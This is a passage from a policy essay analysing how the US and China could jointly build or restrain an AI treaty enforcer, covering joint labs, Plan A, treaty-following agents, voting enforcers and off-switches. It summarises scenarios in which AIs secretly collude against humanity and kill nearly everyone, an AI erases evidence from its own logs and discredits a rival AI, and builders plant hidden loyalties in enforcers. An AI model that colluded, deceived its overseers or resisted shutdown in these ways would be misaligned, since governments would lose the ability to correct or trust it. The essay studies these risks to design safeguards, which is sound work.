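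Replacement is therefore safest between countries of about the same strength, and a leader could shorten the dangerous period by letting its rival catch up first. The two countries also have to agree on their relative strength. If they are equal but one believes it is twice as strong as the other, that country may start a war that it will lose.

The stronger country should replace its systems first. If it defects, all of its rival's systems will fight it, old or new, so it makes no difference how many the rival has replaced. A country with 200 units could replace 50 of them while a rival with 100 replaced none. If the stronger country then defected, its 150 old units would face the 50 new ones and the rival's 100. It would also be fairly safe from its rival, which could attack with only 100 units and would face 200.

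All this assumes that the new system is loyal to neither side. If the weaker country in this example secretly controlled the new system, it would also have 150 units, and would win if the stronger country replaced any more. So the weaker country becomes safe from an open betrayal at exactly the point where the stronger one becomes vulnerable to a secret one. If the countries are equally strong, a secret loyalty is dangerous from the first replacement. At 30% replacement, the favoured country would have the 130 units and its victim the 70.

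Surprise attacks and hidden reserves would make defection easier, especially early on. When two equal countries have replaced a tenth of their systems, a defector has 90 units against 110. It could draw level by destroying 20 units or by having hidden 20 of its own. Once they have replaced 30%, it would need to destroy or have hidden 60. Nuclear submarines that the new system couldn't reach would give the victim some protection whatever the count. The exact thresholds mean little because real wars aren't decided by adding up units, but the advantages of parity and of having the stronger side go first probably don't depend on them.

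### A compromise between the AIs

In *AI 2027*, America replaces its chips as planned under international monitoring, and the new ones do run Consensus-1. But neither government controls the AI that negotiated for it. America's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 agreed in 2028 to support each other's interests against the humans. Consensus-1 is a genuine compromise between the two AIs' goals, and the American and Chinese peoples have no part in it. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

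This is a story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend the path it describes. But co-design could go wrong in a similar way without such extreme villains. Governments would need AI advisers because the work would be too fast and complicated for people to check by hand. If the advisers draft the specification, choose the training data and report that the tests went well, a government can use its veto well only if their advice is sound.

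The same group published a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two AIs from rival American companies have to examine each other for bad intentions. One of them, Agent-4, is working against its makers. It has removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to everything suspicious about the other AI, Elara-3. Human experts can't be sure which to believe. The White House eventually shuts down Agent-4 because the AI is more likely than not to be dangerous. Meanwhile, China's leading AI, which is secretly cooperating with Agent-4, encourages Chinese experts to doubt the American findings.

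Each government would therefore need an adviser that was loyal to it and good enough to catch the other side's tricks. Two advisers help only if they don't share the same faults. If each has a 10% chance of being secretly disloyal to its own government, and the chances are independent, both are disloyal only 1% of the time. If one country built its adviser from the other's stolen weights, as China does in the second scenario, the chance that both are disloyal could be close to 10%. Even one loyal adviser may not be enough if the disloyal one is much cleverer.

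The governments could reduce the risk by using older and weaker advisers that people understand better. They could also keep the advisers from talking privately, and accept only design choices that each adviser could explain to human engineers on both sides. These limits would slow the project and might rule out the best designs. But if people can't follow the design, neither government would have much reason to believe that the system is a compromise between the two countries.

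### A joint laboratory

Human engineers from both countries could start working together long before AI advisers are good enough to design an enforcer. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two governments jointly set up the world's best AI laboratory. They suggest combining the talent and knowledge of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek, and calling the result OpenSeek.

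Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, share the worry that a country losing an AI race might attack before the race ends. But they think an agreement to stop building advanced AI would sacrifice too much. Unlike scrapping missiles, which frees money for schools and hospitals, it would mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of wealth.

Sharing the technology would avoid this cost, since a model can be copied for almost nothing. But if each country merely promised to share its best model, it could secretly develop a better one and hand over an inferior version. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory so good that no secret project could beat it. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, and it would offer the highest pay and the most computing power. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, each country would know it had the best AI available.

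The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would also divide the chips for running the models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country whose rival can run 10,000 times as many copies.

Espionage seems an obvious objection, since Chinese and American researchers would learn each other's methods every day. Goldstein and Salib call this a "feature", because when two rivals both benefit from keeping level, leaks between them do no harm, and sharing ideas speeds up the work for both. Their reply is convincing for methods that the two governments have agreed to share. But researchers could also leak to other countries, or learn about chip designs and military projects outside the deal. If the laboratory built an enforcer, its staff, like inspectors, would also learn how to fool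 it.

The equal division of chips is also Goldstein and Salib's main protection against a country that contributes more and then dominates. Suppose the United States has 80 units of computing power and China has 20. An equal division would move 30 units to China, and Americans would ask what they were getting in return. China could offer money, electricity or engineers, but Goldstein and Salib don't specify how much. The transfer would at least bring the two countries close to parity, where replacing both sides' systems would be safest.

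Each country might also hold back its best researchers and ideas for a secret national project. That project could combine all the joint laboratory's knowledge with its own discoveries, so it might well get ahead. The two governments would therefore still have to monitor each other's chips. Even so, a joint laboratory would do more for the two partners than inspection could, because it would give both the know-how, let both watch the training from the first day and end the period when only one had the system. Countries outside the laboratory would not get these benefits.

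### One specification from two governments

Averaging two countries' goals is the simplest way to combine them, but it can produce a system that one country would never accept. Dai first suggested averaging for AI systems and soon found this problem. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) gives the example of one AI that wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60% into staples. A merged AI that averaged their goals would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the difference were tiny, so the AI with the slightly worse chance would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a system that only maximises the average has no reason to toss one.

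Averaging beliefs can also stop a merged AI from acting where each AI alone would have. Dai imagines two AIs that find a locked safe. Opening it is worth 3 to each of them, and each try uses up something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Alone, each would value its own guess at 2.7, more than the 2 it would use up, and would try it. A merged AI would give each combination a 45% chance, which makes a guess worth only 1.35, so it would try neither.

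An enforcer could fail in the same way. Suppose America is 90% sure a third country has hidden a laboratory at one site, China is 90% sure it is at another, and the treaty allows inspections only at sites with at least a 60% probability. A system that averaged the two estimates would inspect neither site. Arms control treaties avoid this by giving each side a number of inspections to use as it likes. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 a year. An enforcer's specification could do the same, and have the two sides take turns when they want incompatible things.

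The two governments could develop most of the specification from cases. Each would separately write down how the enforcer should rule on the same thousand imaginary disputes, with the countries' names removed. They could train the system on the cases where they agreed and negotiate about the rest. This would be much quicker than arguing over every principle. They would need to check the English and Chinese versions against each other, because a model might learn slightly different rules from each.

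They would also have to specify who could switch the system off. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, points out that an AI that lets people shut it down probably can't merge with one that doesn't. Merging an American system that obeys Washington with a Chinese one that obeys Beijing raises a similar problem, because the merged system can't obey both governments if they disagree.

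The two sides will get stuck on some clauses, so the treaty has to provide for deadlock in advance. If a deadlock stops the whole project, the country that is happier without an enforcer can demand almost anything. If the project goes ahead with the existing draft, whoever wrote the draft has the advantage. Leaving a disputed subject out of the enforcer's mandate is safer for both, although important subjects are likely to be disputed. If they disagreed about an update, they could keep the old version until they agreed on a new one, but the old version would become easier to fool as other AI systems improved. They would therefore need to set a date on which an outdated version would lose its powers.

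Rivals have also let outsiders break ties. In 1981 the United States and Iran, which had just ended a hostage crisis, set up a tribunal in The Hague for financial claims. Each country appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from elsewhere. If the two sides can't agree on those three, an outside official chooses them. In 1984 two of the Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague, but the tribunal survived and has dealt with more than 3,900 cases. It was helped by having a fund of Iranian money to pay American claimants. The designers of an enforcer could have each side submit a complete draft of a disputed clause and require a similar panel to choose one unchanged. Each side would then have a reason to make its own draft moderate.

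Negotiators may find agreement easier before anyone knows who will lead in AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares such deals to insurance, which a homeowner can buy only before lightning strikes. Suppose one country will end up with all of some future resource, and each country values a percentage share at its square root, so that 100% is worth 10 and 50% is worth about 7.1. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth 5 to each, and both prefer an equal split. If one has an 80% chance, the gamble is worth 8 to it and 2 to its rival, so both should accept any split that gives the favourite between 64% and 96%. Once the favourite has won, it has no reason to accept less than 100%.

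### Where the US-China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue then lapsed until a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Combining AI talks with trade talks gives AI a place in meetings that the governments want to hold anyway, but it also makes it easier for either side to break off the AI talks in a quarrel about tariffs.

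Xi made a state visit to the United States later that month. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to hold the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

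US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also described the dialogue as a way to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. None of these announcements mentions building anything together, inspecting each other's models or limiting what either country may develop.

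American sceptics fear that China would exploit a more ambitious agreement by using the talks to learn about American AI and to press for more chips. They also fear that a secretive one-party state could cheat more easily than a country with independent courts and newspapers. They can point to September 2015, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Chinese hacking of American companies seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 a senior American official was saying that China had broken the agreement. This is a good reason to insist on verification but a weaker reason to avoid co-design, because co-design would let American engineers watch the work instead of relying on a promise.

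*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that several former American officials think the talks benefit the United States because Washington could gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same things about America. If each side comes mainly to study the other, they may keep meeting for years without either wanting to share control of anything.

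Others hope at most for a narrow technical exchange, in which specialists compare ways of testing models and agree on how to report accidents. The Cold War offers some support for starting small. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea, and their naval officers kept meeting to review it even in the tense early 1980s. But a channel is of no use when one side refuses to talk, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

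The narrow view looks about right for the next few years. The rivals that designed a plutonium detector together took more than eleven years to demonstrate it, and an enforcer would require far more of them. Still, the incident channel gives American and Chinese officials a small joint drafting task to attempt, because they will have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report.

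## Dividing control after construction

Rivals who can't build a system together could each keep building their own and agree to limit what any builder can do afterwards. They might publish how they train their models, hold the off-switches to each other's data centres, bind their AI agents to a common treaty, or require several enforcers to agree before any of them acts. All these arrangements assume that some builder may be dishonest.

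### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes one such arrangement in detail in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). The plan is a recommendation written as a story, in which the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and every other country can see what those companies are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

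Companies would have to publish their model designs, their training methods and a running log of what their research data centres were doing, while the weights and customers' conversations would stay private. This would shrink three channels of the builder's advantage. The builder would no longer be the only one with the know-how. Anyone who suspected that a model favoured its maker could judge from the published training methods whether the bias was deliberate. They could also see which readings of a rule the training had rewarded. Kokotajlo prefers publication to visits by auditors, because a company could corrupt or fool a few auditors, or do something forbidden the day after they left. Publication wouldn't expose everything, since harmful training data can pass screening, but rival companies would search the records and be eager to find problems.

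The plan would also forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. A six-month lead matters much less when research moves at an ordinary pace, and because the methods would be public, several companies in several countries should reach about the same level. A builder could then do less with sister models or a few months of exclusive access.

Custody is harder to divide, and the plan relies on making new data centres easy to destroy. New American chips would run only while they kept receiving codes from China, and vice versa. Because somebody might find a way around the codes, the countries would also build their new data centres within each other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could seize the American sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before Chinese troops reached them. Kokotajlo thinks such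 a seizure is much less likely to start a world war than missiles landing in Northern Virginia. Each country would keep roughly the computing power it had before the deal, so neither would be helpless.

The sixth channel, the secrets that the system collects, would probably widen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan would put taps on the cables of data centres that run AI for customers, making it technically easy for governments to read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan exempts some traffic from storage, but the essay argues that little in the plan would make governments respect the exemption. In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo said the plan would still work if the exemption were much larger. He also hopes for auditing programs that answer one narrow question and then delete themselves.

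Some chips would stay hidden despite the deal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In the group's main example, China hides the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips under a hydroelectric dam, while the world has about 200 million. Kokotajlo adds that if a project that small could reach superintelligence in two years, the large ones could do it in months, and the world would already be in much more danger than most people think.

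### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

The threat to destroy the new data centres is called mutually assured compute destruction. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, doubts that a government would carry out the threat.

In the story, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while governments hold back better software. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion (a burst of AI systems improving AI) about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times as fast (5²), and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times as fast (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some experiments take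 a week however many chips you have. This is probably right, and it makes the 2040 figure hard to believe, but an explosion lasting a month would still leave very little time to react.

A rival would have to detect the cheating and destroy the chips within days, because the cheater could meanwhile copy its weights to another site, disable the codes and fly in troops to defend its data centres. The rival would also have to be willing to act. Under Plan A, a country that punishes a cheater expects to lose its own data centres in return, which gives it a reason not to punish, just as the expected loss of its own cities gives a country a reason not to fire nuclear missiles. By the late 2030s the punishing country might also lose most of its factories and robots, because the plan makes those easy to destroy too.

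China would have an extra reason to hesitate. In the story's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Of the older chips that neither side can destroy, the United States has 80% and China has 8%. By carrying out the threat, China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. An American president might find that change attractive and look for an excuse to destroy all the chips that can be destroyed.

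Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost is intentional. Countries shouldn't be able to wipe out each other's chips over a tariff, and he expects them to do it only to stop something they fear more. If a country decides that its rival's project isn't frightening enough to justify the loss, the project is probably less dangerous than what would have happened without a deal. This answer is reasonable for obvious threats, but weaker for a builder that advances in small steps, none of which is worth an economic collapse to stop.

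Davidson would rather ban new data centres and let software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, a cheater would need years to build more data centres. Kokotajlo is sympathetic but points out that governments can destroy chips, whereas they can't uninvent an algorithm. Extra computing power also makes it easier to use safety methods that are ten times less efficient.

Davidson also suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval, which would make the threat believable. But those systems would be a global AI enforcer, so both countries would want to know who had built them.

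### Who settles disputes, and who gets left out

Plan A's main option between complaining and destroying the world's data centres is diplomacy. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, American regulators are alarmed, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that states sign agreements to replace such contests with a procedure. It also doubts that the threat to destroy data centres would be used only against dangerous AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could destroy everyone's chips and come out ahead. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better procedure and that even an unstructured deal is better than none. But without a procedure, the weaker party would usually lose disputes to the side that can threaten more.

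The threat also gets more complicated with more than two powers. Europe would have to put some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States then couldn't stop a European project without China's help, and it couldn't stop a project that China and Europe started together.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats host countries such as Canada and Mongolia as convenient geography. He also warns that data centres built to be vulnerable invite seizure, and that in a false alarm each side may feel it must act before it loses the chance. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, some other country will accept, because a host gains jobs and the ability to destroy the chips itself. That would be a big gain for Mongolia, but it would also mean that one more government could disable the data centres.

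Most other countries, which Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", would get a share of the wealth but hardly any say. In one of the group's tabletop exercises, the AI systems were safe, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Publishing the training methods might have warned everyone else without giving them any means to resist.

Plan A would also eventually create an enforcer. Around 2040, according to *Introducing Plan A*, governments would give AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that the systems would refuse a leader who tried to start a war for no reason. By then many countries would have watched for a decade how such systems are made, which is far better than trusting one builder today. *Introducing Plan A* puts the chance that governments adopt something like its plan at 5 to 20%, and the chance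 of total catastrophe even if they do at about 15%.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Under the proposal for treaty-following AI, each state builds and runs its own agents. An agent obeys its government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, an American agent would refuse a general's order to black out Shanghai, and a Chinese agent would refuse an order to black out Chicago. No state would hold another's keys or read another's files, and there would be no central system for a builder to rig.

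*Treaty-Following AI* calls a treaty that states write for this purpose an "AI-guiding treaty." The agents could interpret it under the ordinary rules of international law, which give a treaty's words their usual meaning in light of its context and purpose. Alternatively, the states could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle hard cases. The proposal would also make each state legally responsible for what its agents do, so that a government couldn't blame the software.

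The paper describes the result as verifiable and self-executing, provided that engineers and lawyers can overcome the remaining obstacles. Rivals would check how the agents behave and wouldn't need to read every order a government gave them. But each rival would still need to establish that the approved agents refuse orders that break the treaty. The test with EU law showed that written instructions aren't enough, so the state would have to train the treaty into the weights and let the rival examine them. The state would also have an obvious motive to plant an exception for itself, and an exception that operates only in wartime is as hard to find as any other hidden loyalty.

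The rival must also confirm that the state has no other agents. One data centre running an unrestricted model could do everything the approved agents refuse to do. Inspectors would have to account for the state's chips and check what each was running, so treaty-following AI needs most of the equipment that a central enforcer needs. A state could also give the forbidden job to human hackers, though they would be slower.

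Treaty-following agents are supposed to refuse to attack a weaker state even if it can't fight back, which is an advantage over deterrence. But if one state's agents are much stronger, they would be better at finding legal ways to hurt a rival and at arguing that a doubtful act was legal. The weaker state's agents might not even notice. The stronger state could also decide to break the treaty openly and retrain its agents to drop the restriction. This might take days, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safety rules. The treaty could require agents to report such retraining and refuse to help with it, which would force the government to rely on people or older models, but nothing in the design would stop it after that. Treaty-following agents therefore protect much better against accidental violations or a general's whim than against a national decision to break the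 treaty.

### Several enforcers that must agree

States that do want a central power to punish violators could commission three enforcers from different builders and allow a penalty only if at least two approve it. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that someone secretly controls its rulings, and that the three chances are independent. The chance that two or more are captured is

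3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

That is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single enforcer. The number of votes required also matters, because a captured enforcer can protect a guilty state as well as punish an innocent one.

| Votes needed for a penalty | Chance that captured enforcers can impose one | Chance that captured enforcers can block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
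| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A treaty could sensibly require two votes to freeze an account and three to use force, because wrongly attacking a country is much worse than letting a violation pass. The danger may also be lower than the table's figures, because if the United States had captured one enforcer and China another, the two enforcers would agree only on rulings that suited both countries.

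But the benefit depends on independence. If all three builders start from the same base model, a loyalty planted in that model could capture all three enforcers, and the chance that at least two are captured goes back to 10%. A partly shared origin also removes much of the benefit. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance of being compromised, and each builder's own work raises the total risk for its enforcer to 10%. The chance that at least two are captured is then about 5.8%, roughly double what it would be if the risks were independent.

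Independent AI systems are hard to find in practice. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has thoroughly penetrated the American AI companies, and Chinese developers also train models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Plan A would make models even more alike, because everyone could read everyone else's methods. The builders could use separate data, chips and staff, and the members could test for independence by comparing the three systems' mistakes on the same difficult cases. Two systems that repeatedly make the same unusual mistake probably share more than their builders have disclosed.

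The members must also prevent one enforcer from acting alone. A system that can break into any network by itself doesn't need the others' votes. So the enforcers should only judge, and a separate device should count their signed votes and control the weapons and bank connections. That device could perhaps be simple enough for inspectors to check every transistor. But the more the members rely on it, the less any enforcer can do by its own intelligence, and an unwilling great power may defeat slow, centrally approved attacks.

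### Combining central and national powers

Multi-sovereign deterrence divides power between a central body and its member states. An international organisation would keep most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. Its voting rules would allow quick decisions, like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. It could stop dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. Each member could also monitor the facilities and halt them, normally through off-switches that members operate together, but in extreme cases by acting alone. This extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction from a few great powers to all the members.

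The two kinds of power are supposed to check each other. A member can't easily cheat, because most of the chips are in the organisation's buildings, and the organisation can't easily turn on its members, because they can shut it down. For a country such as India, this looks better than Plan A, which gives the power to make the threat mostly to the United States and China.

The organisation would still be a builder. Its engineers would have the know-how, train the models and see the logs. The members' power to halt it works only against misconduct they notice. That power also gives each member leverage, since a member that could stop the world's AI might ask for a great deal in return for leaving it on.

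### Every update has a builder

Members may spend two years checking that an enforcer is honest, but someone then has to replace it. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a system that isn't updated for a year falls behind by a factor of ten (2^(12/3.6)). Whoever builds the next version can choose its data, influence how it interprets the rules and give it a hidden loyalty, just as the first builder could.

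The risk of capture accumulates with each update. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a loyalty that later versions inherit. After ten updates, or five years at two a year, the chance that an enforcer is captured is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With three independent enforcers and a two-vote rule, the chance that captured systems can impose a penalty rises from 0.1% after the first update to about 9% after the tenth. Three enforcers are much safer than one at first, but their protection weakens unless inspectors find and remove loyalties.

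The members could update one enforcer at a time and wait several months before updating the next, so that two familiar systems were always judging alongside the new one. They could compare the new version's rulings with the old version's and investigate every difference. Urgent security fixes would be the weak point, because the members can't spend three months inspecting a repair if hackers have already found the flaw. They could allow emergency changes that only remove abilities, such as disconnecting the enforcer from a network, and require a full inspection for any change that adds one.

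Plan A handles updates better than the other arrangements because outsiders can watch each new version being trained. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about training data that makes its AI "smoother", while the model also gets subtly smarter. By the time an American agency with 200 staff understands this, two American companies and the Europeans have copied the method, and no president wants a diplomatic fight over it. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow software progress by more than half this way, and would prefer to control chips and chip factories, which are easier to count than ideas.

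Treaty-following agents would raise this problem repeatedly, because each state would update its own agents, probably whenever its companies released a better model, and every rival would have to check them again.

### The off-switch

If any member can switch the enforcer off, it can't restrain a member that has decided to cheat, because that member will switch it off first. Making it impossible for anyone to switch off solves this problem, but it also allows whoever captures the enforcer to restrain anyone.

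With many members, a quorum is a fair compromise. Suppose any three of nine members can together stop the enforcer. A violator with only one ally can't stop it, but if the builder captures it to benefit itself and five allies, the other three members can. A quorum of five would restrain a violator with as many as three allies, but an alliance of five could then use a captured enforcer against the other four, who would be one vote short of stopping it.

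With two members there is no such compromise, because either one can stop the system alone or both must agree to stop it. If either can stop it alone, the system can't bind either of them. If both must agree, a builder that has captured the system will never agree to stop it. The United States and China could give a third party the deciding vote, but both would then try to control that party, much as they might with a neutral builder.

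The tension is weakest for a system that only monitors. If China turned it off, everyone would notice and conclude much the same as if it had reported a violation. A stronger enforcer could work similarly if any member could suspend penalties for a week while monitoring continued. A violator that did so would delay its penalties by a week but expose itself. This would work for sanctions or a frozen bank account. But a war might be over in a week, so the other members would need to keep some weapons of their own.

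Plan A accepts the first horn of the dilemma but adds a deterrent. Either country can stop the other's new chips, but it expects to lose its own if it does, so it will act only in an emergency. This protects each country from the other fairly well and binds neither to anything else.

All these rules assume that the switch works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. An enforcer meant to survive attack by a great power comes close to that description, because its designers would have to make it resist every attempt to disable it except the authorised one. A violator would try hard to forge or block that authorisation.

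### An agreement that human inspectors run

MIRI's draft treaty avoids these problems by not having a superhuman enforcer. People would check compliance, and governments would impose the penalties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the treaty, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop AI from advancing until somebody knows how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later.

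The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low, since Apertus, a Swiss model that was about two years behind the frontier, used nearly seven times as many operations. People could keep using existing AI systems, but research that moved towards superintelligence, or that made the treaty harder to verify, would be illegal.

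Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and the coalition would then monitor how the owners used them. Monitoring chips doesn't show what researchers are thinking, so inspectors would also interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. The treaty explicitly supports separate checking by the United States and China, so each could rely on its own spies and wouldn't have to trust an inspectorate to be impartial, which is sensible after what happened in Iraq.

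Most of the builder's advantage would disappear, because without an enforcer nobody would write its updates or hold its keys. The secrets channel would remain, since human inspectors can pass on what they see, and the countries that already had the best models would keep them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, verification might leak sensitive information, and some governments might abuse their new powers.

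The low limit also makes small clusters important. At the speed assumed earlier for a skilled developer, about 160 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, using roughly as much electricity as a large supermarket. A cheat exceeding the limit tenfold in the same time would need about 1,600 chips. Scher and colleagues say that frontier development takes thousands of chips. That is true today, but the agreement restricts research as well as chips because it has to last while people remember, or rediscover, more efficient methods.

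No inspector could force the United States or China to comply. If either left the agreement, the other could respond with sanctions, sabotage or war, as it can now. Scher and colleagues are counting on both governments being frightened enough of superintelligence to stay in. They may be, but that fear wouldn't make them keep an agreement about missiles or borders, whereas a global AI enforcer was supposed to enforce those agreements too.

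The AI Futures Project's main objection to a long halt is that agreements between rivals seldom last. Alexander notes that Russia and the United States kept their nuclear treaties going for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The commenter on the project's announcement who imagined the Indian company also proposes destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that the race would take 10 to 20 years to restart if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worries that a country that had secretly kept 100,000 chips would have an enormous advantage, because nobody else would have anything to match them.
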